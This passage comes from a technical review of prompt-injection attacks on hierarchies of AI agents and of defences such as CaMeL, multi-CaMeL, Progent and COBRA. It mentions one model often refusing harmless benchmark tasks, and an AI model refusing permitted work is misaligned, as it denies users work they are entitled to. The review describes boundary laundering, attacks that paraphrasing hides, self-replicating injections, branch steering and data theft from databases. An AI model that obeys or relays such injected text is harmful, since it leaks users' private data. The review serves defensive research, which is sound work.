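Rewriting can also help the attacker. Naik and colleagues tested their hierarchy with fairly blunt attack texts, which Claude Sonnet 4 often identified as suspicious. They used ten texts, each in two versions. One version included the exact database command for retrieving the private data, and the other assumed the attacker didn't know how the database was organized. With five user questions, three database sizes and ten repetitions, this made 3,000 runs for each of the five models.

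Naik and colleagues then combined Sonnet 4, which had leaked no data by email, with GPT-4.1-mini, the most vulnerable model.

| Orchestrator | Subagents | Queries per leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 4 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1-mini | 6 to 16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 and 250 in two of the six settings, no leaks in the other four |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks |

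Using the more robust model as the orchestrator helped only a little. When GPT-4.1-mini was the database agent, it rephrased the injected instruction in a way that obscured its purpose. The orchestrator received only this version and no longer recognized the threat, so the instruction survived.

The more robust model was much more useful where it read the attacker's own words. A company that runs cheap subagents under a strong orchestrator would have the less robust model there instead. A filter that looks for suspicious phrasing could have the same problem, since an agent may have removed that phrasing before the filter sees the message.

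Naik and colleagues changed both subagents at once, so some of the protection in the third row may have come from Sonnet 4 declining to send the data as the notification agent. To isolate the effect of rewording, a tester could give the same orchestrator each injection in its original form and in the database agent's paraphrase.

### Whether an extra agent helps

Naik and colleagues also compared a database agent working alone with the same agent under an orchestrator. In both cases, the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public database table, so the results are directly comparable. The table gives the number of queries per successful attack across the three database sizes, for attackers who didn't know how the database was organized.

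| Model | Database agent alone | Database agent under an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 to 42 | 8 to 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167 to 250 | 42 to 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 to 39 | 24 to 62 |
| o4-mini | 250 with two databases, no successes with the third | 225 to 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | 78 to 500 |

An orchestrator made Gemini 2.5 Flash somewhat safer, at least with the larger databases. But attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded roughly three to five times as often with an orchestrator as without one, and Sonnet 4 leaked data only with one. The figures for o4-mini and Sonnet 4 are less certain because they come from very few successful attacks.

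One possible reason for the increase is that the injected instruction can pass up to the orchestrator and back down. A database agent that resisted the instruction in a record may obey it when the orchestrator assigns it as a task.

The results were just as inconsistent when Naik and colleagues added two more subagents to the hierarchy that could send email. They conclude that a model's safety as a single agent does not indicate how safe it will be in a hierarchy, and vice versa. Their figures for copying data and for emailing it are not comparable because the attacker's goal differs.

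All these results depend on one fixed set of ten injection texts, although the set was written for a hierarchy of agents. In the email test, o4-mini leaked data once in 3,000 runs, and the text that succeeded presented the theft as a step to complete before the user's task could continue. Without texts of that kind, o4-mini would have had a perfect score. Sonnet 4's perfect score in the same test may also depend on the choice of texts.

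### A stronger attacker at the entry point

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones are harder to hijack. Some evidence for this comes from GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI announced in July 2026. OpenAI trained it with about as much compute as it used for some of its largest training runs of this kind, and used it to make GPT-5.6 more robust.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the training as self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models learn at the same time. In each round, the attacker receives a goal and a place to write, such as one search result. It can test texts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task. Training against several defenders discourages the attacker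 from relying on the quirks of one model.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates of only 2.94% to 3.77% against the three versions of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's tests of indirect injection. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, entry agents had passed on 56% to 94% of the injections. The attacks and success criteria differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of the improvement.

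GPT-Red's results also apply only to the entry agent. In the training that Wallace and colleagues describe, the attacker can change a single tool response or a limited set of files, and its reward depends on how the agent that reads them behaves. Squaring 3.77% would not give the success rate against two GPT-5.6 agents in a row, because a text that works on the first is more likely than average to work on the second.

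OpenAI's figure for direct injections, about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from a test in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. A subagent that receives the attacker's request as a task from its orchestrator may detect no conflict with any other instruction, so this figure also doesn't measure whether an injection survives the second hop.

### Instructions that copy themselves

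An attacker can try to avoid dilution by making each agent copy the injected text word for word. Naik and colleagues trace the idea of prompts that spread between models to *Prompt Infection*, a 2024 paper by Lee and Tiwari that showed how such prompts can exploit agents' trust in one another. Lee and Tiwari studied decentralized groups of agents, but Naik and colleagues consider a similar attack plausible under an orchestrator if the attacker adapts it to the hierarchy.

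In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its own models were vulnerable to self-replicating injections, which it had found in June while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. In these exercises, the attacker also had to make the model repeat the injected text somewhere others could read it. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes examples involving emails, files, code comments and Slack messages. In one, the agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file.

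In the email and file examples, the attacker and the vulnerable model were both based on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack example, both were GPT-5.5, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report. OpenAI describes the Slack attack as having several hops, but these were a series of messages that one agent read, and the instruction did not pass between agents.

All of this happened in simulations, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them. As Cross points out, the published examples show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents passing it on. They show that an agent can cause the harm and also reproduce the instruction intact, but they don't measure how often a second agent would read the copy, obey it and copy it again. A second agent running the same model might well obey and copy it, since it would receive the same text that had worked on the first.

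When an injected instruction copies itself, its spread also depends on how many agents read each copy. Suppose each hijacked agent writes to ten others, and 20% of them obey the instruction and copy it. Each hijacked agent then leads to two more on average, so the attack spreads. At the same 20% rate, only about 0.03% of attacks would get through a single chain of five hops. A survival rate low enough to protect a tool at the end of a long chain may therefore be too high for a company whose agents all email one another.

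OpenAI has made self-replication one of the goals in GPT-Red's training and expects future models to resist it better. Cross also recommends that software check each agent's output against a fixed format before another agent reads it. A similar step protected TradingAgents, which reduced the attacker's text to a table of numbers. Training a model not to copy injections may be less effective against injections that survive rewording, as they did when GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased them for its orchestrator.

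## Why securing each agent does not secure the hierarchy

Training and filtering both depend on a model recognizing an attack. Other defenses are designed on the assumption that a model may obey anything it reads, and they use ordinary software to limit the consequences. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a leading example. It was designed for single agents, and a hierarchy can remain vulnerable even if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

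### A planner that never reads the data

CaMeL builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Suppose one agent has all the tools in the job applicant example, and the user asks it to send Julie a summary on Slack. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program that queries the database, has the results summarized and sends the summary to Julie.
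2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the applicants' records in a variable that the planning model cannot read.
3. The interpreter gives the records to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model writes the summary, and the interpreter stores it in another variable.
4. The interpreter sends the summary to Julie.

If a record contains an injected instruction to email the data to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But the model has no way to send email, and no step in the program sends any.

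The interpreter also tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, it can check these tags against security policies, such as a rule against emailing private data to anyone who may not read it.

Without such policies, an attacker can still change what the agent sends. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can rewrite the contents of that email, though it cannot add a second one.

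### Control-flow integrity

In computer security, a program has control-flow integrity if it can follow only the paths its rules permit, whatever input an attacker gives it. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt the idea to agents. They define a control-flow plan as a program, written in advance, that determines which tools an agent calls and in what order, given the results of earlier steps. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always stays within such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

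A plan can have branches. For example, a program might book a meeting if the calendar is free and send an apology if it is not. Untrusted data can determine which branch runs, but it cannot add a branch that the planning model did not write.

For a hierarchy, the plan has to cover all the agents' tool calls together and follow from what the human user asked the orchestrator. But a subagent treats its parent as its user. If the parent's message contains a stranger's text, the subagent can satisfy the definition for a single agent while the hierarchy violates the one for a system.

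### Three protected agents and a stolen summary

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with the three agents in the applicant example, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 as both the planning model and the quarantined model. They configured no security policies, because a failure of control-flow integrity was enough to show that CaMeL's guarantee does not extend to the hierarchy.

The database agent's planning model wrote a program that retrieved all the applicants' records. The orchestrator's planning model wrote a program that requested the records from the database agent, had the quarantined model summarize them, and called the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. Neither planning model received any records, and both programs were the same whether or not the database contained an injected instruction.

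The orchestrator's program built its last request by joining a fixed phrase to the contents of the summary variable, so the injected instruction became part of the notification agent's task. That agent's planning model must read its task to plan, and it wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie on Slack and then emailed it to the outside address.

Each agent followed a plan based on what its own user had asked, but the system sent an email that the human user had not requested. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, where text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next. A single CaMeL agent with all the tools could not have sent that email, so splitting the work among three protected agents removed a protection.

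Protecting each agent does stop attacks that must hijack the first agent that reads the injected text. The OMNI-LEAK attack, for instance, must make the database agent run an extra query on a private table, and it failed in all five trials against agents running CaMeL.

### A theorem about hierarchies

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general result. If a hierarchy has more than one agent and any of its tools returns untrusted data, the hierarchy lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually. The proof relies on what they call an expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

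- For each of an agent's tools, some request makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
- For any two of an agent's tools, some request makes the agent call one and then the other, with an input to the later call that depends on the earlier result. Calling a subagent counts as using a tool, and the agent may use the same tool twice.

An agent may have a tool that returns untrusted data, such as a database query. Because the hierarchy has more than one agent, this agent has a subagent or a parent.

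If an agent that can query untrusted data has a subagent, some request makes the agent run a query and then give the subagent a task that depends on the result. The subagent's plan then depends on untrusted data.

If an agent that reads data has a parent, some request will make the parent ask the agent for that data and then give it another task that depends on the answer. For example, an orchestrator might ask the database agent for an applicant's record, then ask it to look up the former employer named in the record. The database agent's plan for the lookup then depends on text that the applicant wrote. This can happen even in the smallest hierarchy, with one orchestrator and one subagent.

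Most useful hierarchies will satisfy the assumption, because an orchestrator that could never use one answer in its next request would have little advantage over a fixed script. Developers can build systems that do not satisfy it, for example by letting subagents accept only tasks from a fixed list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar restriction for an agent that collects invoices. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as an invoice.

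The theorem is less informative about how much danger a hierarchy is in. It shows that some request would let untrusted data affect a plan, but not that a real user would make that request or that an attacker could profit from it. The proof also assumes that changing an agent's task can change its plan. The definition of control-flow integrity treats all such influence alike, so inserting a postal code into a task violates it just as inserting a whole web page does, although a postal code has almost no room for an instruction.

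### Separate channels for instructions and data

To prevent boundary laundering, Peters-Gill and colleagues designed multi-CaMeL, which splits each request to a subagent into a message and a set of variables. The subagent's planning model reads the message but not the contents of the variables, which its program can retrieve when it runs. In the applicant example, the message to the notification agent would contain the instruction to send the supplied text to the supplied recipient, and a variable would contain the summary.

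The parent's planning model has instructions to put anything that came from a tool into the variables. The interpreter enforces this by rejecting any message that depends on a tool's output, so the protection does not depend on the model following the instructions. The interpreter also keeps each variable's tags attached when the variable passes to another agent, so that security policies can apply across the whole hierarchy.

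The argument that this restores control-flow integrity starts with the orchestrator, whose plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Since its messages cannot depend on tool output, its subagents' planning models also read only trusted text. The same holds for every agent below them. Replacing each call to a subagent with that subagent's plan therefore gives a single plan for the whole system that untrusted text has not influenced.

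This doesn't contradict the theorem, because multi-CaMeL violates the expressivity assumption. A parent can still pass on what it has learned from a tool, but can't put that information into the text the subagent plans from.

### Results on MultiAgentDojo

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both setups on MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo for hierarchies. Dividing the tools among subagents barely changed the difficulty of the tasks. Without CaMeL or any attack, the five models completed an average of about 68% of tasks on both AgentDojo and MultiAgentDojo.

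The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) over the 949 cases and the share of the 97 user tasks completed without an attack.

| Model | ASR: no CaMeL | ASR: CaMeL on each agent | ASR: multi-CaMeL | Tasks: no CaMeL | Tasks: CaMeL on each agent | Tasks: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
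| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

Running CaMeL on each agent stopped nearly all the attacks. About nine of 4,745 trials (0.2%) succeeded, all on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro and all through boundary laundering. In one, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The websites contained an injected instruction to send a link to somebody else. The orchestrator's program pasted a page into a task for the Slack agent, whose planning model then added the extra message.

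The attacks succeeded only nine times, even though the theorem implies that almost every hierarchy has this weakness. One likely reason is that the injection texts come from a benchmark for single agents. An attacker who knew that every agent ran CaMeL could write text aimed at the planning model of the second or third agent. The attacker might not even need to persuade the earlier agents, because their programs copy text from one variable to another without evaluating it. Peters-Gill and colleagues did not test such an attacker, so the 0.2% may greatly understate the risk of protecting agents one by one.

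Multi-CaMeL's 0.0% comes from the same fixed set. Since GPT-5.5 also scored zero without CaMeL, the benchmark cannot show whether either defense adds protection on that model.

### The cost of planning blind

With multi-CaMeL, the models completed about half as many tasks as they did without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional drop, compared with protecting each agent separately, modest. That is fair for Claude Fable 5, which dropped one percentage point, but GPT-5.5 dropped 7 points, GPT-4.1 dropped 13, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped 16.

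Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognized the benchmark as a security test, so its figures are hard to interpret. Peters-Gill and colleagues count 52 of the 97 tasks as refused, apparently including tasks it refused in only some setups. Of the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

The additional drop in completion from multi-CaMeL was smaller on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. Running CaMeL on each agent reduced completion there by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2.

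Most failures occurred because the planning models had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a subagent could not find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for similar ones. The orchestrator's program was already written, so it continued without adjusting for the substitution.

A completed task is not always useful either. In a multi-CaMeL run of the website task that Peters-Gill and colleagues publish and count as completed, the planning model praised both sites' content in a program it wrote before any agent had visited the sites. The run is also a poor demonstration of the separate channels, because the attack would probably have failed without them. The only website text that the orchestrator passed to the Slack agent was an email address.

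The AgentDojo benchmark favors defenses that plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. When the paper tested defenses on 60 tasks that all require such changes, CaMeL's utility fell sharply.

Security policies would also reduce utility. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on policy checks halves CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The figures for multi-CaMeL don't include this loss, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without policies.

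### Whether a proof replaces adaptive tests

Rewording an attack can defeat a detector, but multi-CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on wording. If untrusted text cannot reach a planning model, it cannot add an action to the plan, however it is worded. A sound proof is better evidence of security against this kind of attack than any number of failed attempts.

AgentDojo's attacks are mostly of this kind, since they try to make an agent do something extra. The 0.0% result therefore mainly confirms that the software worked as designed. It provides little evidence about attacks that the guarantee does not cover, which are the ones an adaptive attacker would try.

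Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that the evidence for defenses that enforce security outside the model comes mostly from fixed injection sets. Testing on fixed sets also made detectors and specially trained models look strong until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Exceptions include Progent, whose developers tested it against adaptive attacks.

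Progent checks each tool call against a list of permitted calls. A language model writes the list and can extend it as the agent works, so an attacker can try to manipulate that model into permitting a harmful call. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a company building security tools of this type, wrote an attack that presents the harmful action as a routine, already approved step. They ran it on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, using eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and repeated the whole test three times.

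| Environment | No defense, standard template | Progent, standard template | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the template on average, which is more informative about the attack than about Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the milder wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. A real attacker would keep whichever text worked better, and choosing the better one for each environment gives an average of 4.8%. The adaptive attack was also a single handwritten template that nobody revised in response to results. The test shows that Progent withstood two texts on a weak model, and Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack.

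They end by asking whether an attack could succeed using only actions that the agent is authorized to take.

### Attacks that stay within the plan

Five months later, *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that do this. In one of its 90 cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but a false claim in the buyer's evidence raises the refund to $1,074.99. The agent was going to issue a refund anyway, so the attack changes the amount without adding an action.

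Progent hardly lowered the average attack success rate over five models, which was 15.4% with it and 17.0% without any defense. CaMeL reduced the rate to 1.3%, but only with policies that Zhang and colleagues wrote to require crucial values, such as amounts and recipients, to come from trusted fields. With those policies, the agents completed 13.3% of the tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 95.3% without a defense. Multi-CaMeL can carry the tags that such policies need, but nobody has measured how many tasks a hierarchy would complete under those policies.

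An attacker can also influence which of the planned branches an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and named this attack "branch steering". These agents' plans routinely include a step for closing cookie notices. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could trick the agent into clicking it, which would take the agent to the attacker's website without adding anything to the plan.

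In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested this version of CaMeL on 74 attacks that manipulate planned branches or the values used in them. Sixty-five succeeded, compared with 67 against an ordinary agent with no separate planner. The same version blocked every attack in 51 cases from an older benchmark, which CaMeL's separation of planning from reading does cover. These tests used single agents without security policies, but multi-CaMeL also explicitly allows branch steering, and it too was evaluated without policies.

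AgentDojo offers few opportunities for branch steering. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.7 branches, most of which depended on values that the plan itself had set. Their plans for operating a computer averaged 39.7 branches. A planner that cannot see the data prepares for surprises by adding branches, so making multi-CaMeL more useful in this way could also give attackers more branches to choose from.

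Zingrillo and colleagues built COBRA, a defense that limits the websites, tools and values each branch may use. It blocked all 199 attacks in their full benchmark and kept 97% of the utility that the CaMeL version had without attacks. But the benchmark is their own fixed set of attacks. A model also writes the limits, and when they checked 30 cases by hand, the limits were too strict in one and would have allowed an unauthorized operation in another.

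### Gaps in the software and its assumptions

A proof about a design applies to the running system only if the software implements the design correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to record what a value depends on. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter does not mark the variable as depending on the balance. But anyone who sees the word "rich" learns that the balance is high.

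Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits this flaw, so its check on messages could miss a dependency. In ordinary programs, the damage would probably be limited, because data that gets past the check this way selects among texts that the planning model wrote and doesn't insert the attacker's own words. Exploiting the flaw also requires the planning model to happen to write a program with a dependency that the check misses.

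Garby and colleagues found another leak in the loop that restarts CaMeL after a failed run. Whether a policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it. Multi-CaMeL does not retry failed runs, so it avoids this leak.

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents whose interpreter comes with machine-checked proofs. Its central guarantee, which is stricter than control-flow integrity, is that untrusted inputs cannot affect the protected results except by preventing the program from finishing. Programs can make explicit exceptions, since an agent that could never act on outside information would often be useless. An agent built in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks.

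All these systems also need correct labels for which text to trust. CaMeL trusts the user's request, but users sometimes paste in text from strangers. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the labels are then wrong from the start, as is everything the software derives from them. An attacker who can get a user to paste a paragraph into a request does not need to get past the interpreter.

Finally, the argument for multi-CaMeL covers only tree-shaped hierarchies, in which each subagent has one parent and agents communicate only through tasks and results. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory, message queues and direct contact between agents at the same level to future work. If several parents shared a subagent that remembered earlier conversations, one parent's untrusted data could affect the subagent's work for another. The comment thread that connected Google's triage agent to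 its review agent was also outside any such tree, so multi-CaMeL's check on messages would not have applied to it.

Other researchers are working on defenses that don't need a tree. *SafeFlow* (2026) follows untrusted text through a graph of the tasks, messages and tool calls that the system's software records, and looks for harmful combinations that no single agent can see. *CONTINUITY* (2026) requires a signed record each time information passes from one security control to another. It tests these connections by removing security information between controls, the kind of loss that let a stranger's text become the notification agent's task.

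## When a failed attack counts as evidence of robustness

A proof like the one for multi-CaMeL covers only some of the attacks on a hierarchy. For the others, developers have to rely on attacks that failed, and a search that finds nothing can have three explanations:

- No attack exists within the limits of the test, such as the number of tries and the places where the attacker can write.
- An attack exists, but the search was too weak to find it. The attacking model may have written poor texts, refused to write injections or kept to a few techniques.
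- An attack exists, but the search had no usable feedback. Every try scored zero, so the search could not learn which texts had come closest.

An attack success rate of zero can mean that no successful attack exists, that the search was too weak to find one, or that the attacker lacked feedback to guide its search. Only the first is robustness. The other two often occur together, since a better attacker gets its first success sooner and can then build on it. A weak search needs a better attacker or more tries, while a search without feedback needs a better signal.

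### Sparse feedback in long chains

Suppose an injected instruction has to get past three agents, and a typical text has a 10% chance with each. If the chances multiply, one try in a thousand succeeds. A search with 150 tries has about a 14% chance of producing at least one success. The other 86% of the time, the tester records a perfect score for a system that an attacker can break.

| Agents to get past | Success per try | Expected successes in 150 tries | Chance of at least one | Tries needed for a 95% chance of one |
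|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15 | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.5 | 78% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.15 | 14% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.015 | 1.5% | 29,956 |

With one agent, an attacker can compare about 15 successes with 135 failures to find what distinguishes them. With three agents in a chain, the attacker usually has no successes to learn from, even though each agent is as easy to fool as before. Real chains may be somewhat easier to attack than the table suggests, because a text that works on one agent often works on the next.

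Part of the problem is that an attacker can observe very little. An outsider who wants the applicant data knows only whether the email arrived, so a text that failed at the last of three agents gets the same score as one that the first agent ignored.

Failed attacks can still be informative if they are graded. Hofer and colleagues used a judge model that scored attempts from 1 to 10, so a text earned partial credit if the agent seemed willing to follow it. In a hierarchy of agents, the judge must be able to read the messages between agents for such a score to show where an instruction failed.

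### A search that earned no reward

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that trains a model to respond to text containing an injection as it would if the injection were absent. On the open-weight model Gemma-4-12B, the defense reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%. The researchers also tried PISmith, an adaptive reinforcement-learning attacker. For most combinations of model and defense, its reward stayed at exactly zero, so the attacking model had no signal to learn from.

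Dhouib and colleagues left these runs out of their results and limited their claims to fixed attacks, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They do not specify which combinations scored zero, or whether these included any undefended models. Fixed attacks had succeeded against undefended Gemma in nearly 40% of cases, so a zero for that model would point to a problem with the search or its setup.

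*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this problem and explains why standard training struggles when successes are rare. The attacking model writes a group of texts for each task, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those that scored above the group's average. If every text fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing about how to succeed. If one or two succeed, the model may start to write near copies of them and stop exploring. The many failures can also outweigh the few successes in training.

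Yin and colleagues made two changes. They rewarded variety whenever the texts became too uniform, and they gave rare successes more weight. They then attacked Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections, on 13 sets of tasks such as answering questions about documents. The same attacking model, trained on the same 100 examples, gave very different results:

| Training method | Average success per try |
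|---|---|
| Standard | 5% |
| Extra weight on successes only | 9% |
| Reward for variety only | 57% |
| Both changes | 87% |

A developer using the standard method would have thought the model quite robust. On one set of long documents, PISmith succeeded in 61% of tries, while five of the seven other attacks Yin and colleagues tested scored zero.

But PISmith still needs some successes to start from, since extra weight has no effect when there are none. This may be why Dhouib and colleagues got zeros, but they would also have got zeros if no working attack existed. They note that a more informative signal would have required changing PISmith's procedure, which they considered out of scope.

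### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers faced this problem years earlier. An attacker changes an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The usual attack calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, and adjusts the image accordingly in many small steps.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference. Seven obstructed the gradient that attacks relied on. Some used operations that have no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some ran the image through so many steps that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large. The classifiers still made mistakes on slightly altered images, but the attacks could no longer find them.

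Athalye and colleagues redesigned the attack. They ran each defense as usual but replaced the obstructing step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, and they averaged over any randomness. The redesigned attack broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly.

One of the seven defenses converted each color value into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with training on attacked images and reported 80% accuracy under their own attack, which had full access to the model. The redesigned attack reduced this to 30%. The developers' own results were already a sign that their attack was weak. Attacks made for a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who reuses those attacks.

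The closest parallel to a chain of agents is PixelDefend, which cleans up an image in a long series of steps before classifying it. Its developers considered an attack on the whole process impractical, partly because the gradient would vanish over so many steps. They reported 46% accuracy under attack, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%.

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with adaptive tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all thirteen defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. A common mistake in these tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Other attacks maximized a score that did not track success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with simple attacks because their failures are easier to diagnose.

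The analogy with language agents holds for the main point. In both fields, a search that cannot detect progress can make a weak system look strong, and a better signal of progress can reverse the result. Dhouib and colleagues also used PISmith's released code without changes. This resembles the reuse Tramèr and colleagues warn about, though Dhouib and colleagues drew no conclusion from it.

The analogy fails in at least three ways. First, Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when random search finds attacks that gradient search misses. This would often be a false alarm for language agents, since Hofer and colleagues found that random token changes worked about as well as gradients even without an added defense.

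An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool the classifier, so an unlimited attack with a success rate below 100% must be flawed. But no text is certain to hijack every agent, and some designs keep untrusted text away from the planning model. When an attack fails, "no attack exists" is therefore a more realistic explanation for an agent than for an unprotected image classifier.

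Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker artificially to fewer than several thousand steps. The defenses they studied were supposed to withstand attackers who have full access to the model and can run as many steps as they like in private. Someone attacking a company's agent hierarchy, however, may have to send every attempt to the live system, where the operator could notice it. A limit on attempts or a lack of feedback can then be a real obstacle. These obstacles offer much less protection if the attacker can run a private copy of the system, as anyone can with an open-source framework.

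### What zero successes show statistically

Even a perfect score leaves room for a small success rate. If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

GPT-5.5's 0 successes in the 949 cases of MultiAgentDojo give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.32% on the success rate. For 0 successes in 5, the bound is 45%. The upper ends of the corresponding two-sided 95% intervals are 0.39% and 52%.

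Five failed attempts can be weak evidence of robustness. Qiao and colleagues built a hierarchy in which a root agent passed questions to either a facts agent or an agent that held a secret key. A user's request to reveal the key failed in all five trials. When they repeated the same request up to 15 times per trial, it succeeded in three of five trials. A success rate of about 6% per request would explain both results, since five single requests would then all fail 73% of the time. The repetition may also have made the model more likely to comply.

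If the true success rate were equal to the 0.32% bound, an attacker with 150 independent tries would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once. The 949 cases are also not fully independent, because they combine only 97 user tasks with a smaller number of attacker goals. If all cases with the same user task always had the same outcome, there would be only 97 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 3%.

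Results from an adaptive search should be counted by scenario, not by try. If the search fails in all 100 scenarios with 150 tries each, the upper bound on the share of scenarios it can break is about 3%. Treating the 15,000 tries as independent would give a bound of 0.02%, but they aren't independent, because tries within a scenario share the same task and often the same ideas.

Above all, these bounds apply only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. In the Google DeepMind study, weaker attackers broke none of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, which gives the same 3% bound, but the strongest attacker broke 13 with the same 150 queries. Yin and colleagues found an even larger gap on InjecAgent. Both fixed attacks they tried on GPT-5-nano had a success rate of zero, while PISmith succeeded in 95% of tries. More trials with the fixed attacks would have lowered the bound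 without revealing this vulnerability.

### Checks on a null result

Testers can learn more from a failed attack by changing the test, but no set of checks is conclusive. Athalye and colleagues published five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and other researchers began to treat a defense that showed none of them as sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five signs do not cover every case, so their absence does not prove that a defense is sound.

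A tester can check a failed attack by running it again with only the defense turned off, keeping the same agents and hops if the system is a hierarchy. If the attack now works, the earlier failure did not come from a broken setup or from a search too weak to get through that many hops. The search may still be too weak for the defended system, or it may lose its feedback once the defense is on. If the only protection is the model's own training, the tester can put a weaker model in the same hierarchy. On MultiAgentDojo, for example, the attacks that never worked on GPT-5.5 often worked on GPT-4.1.

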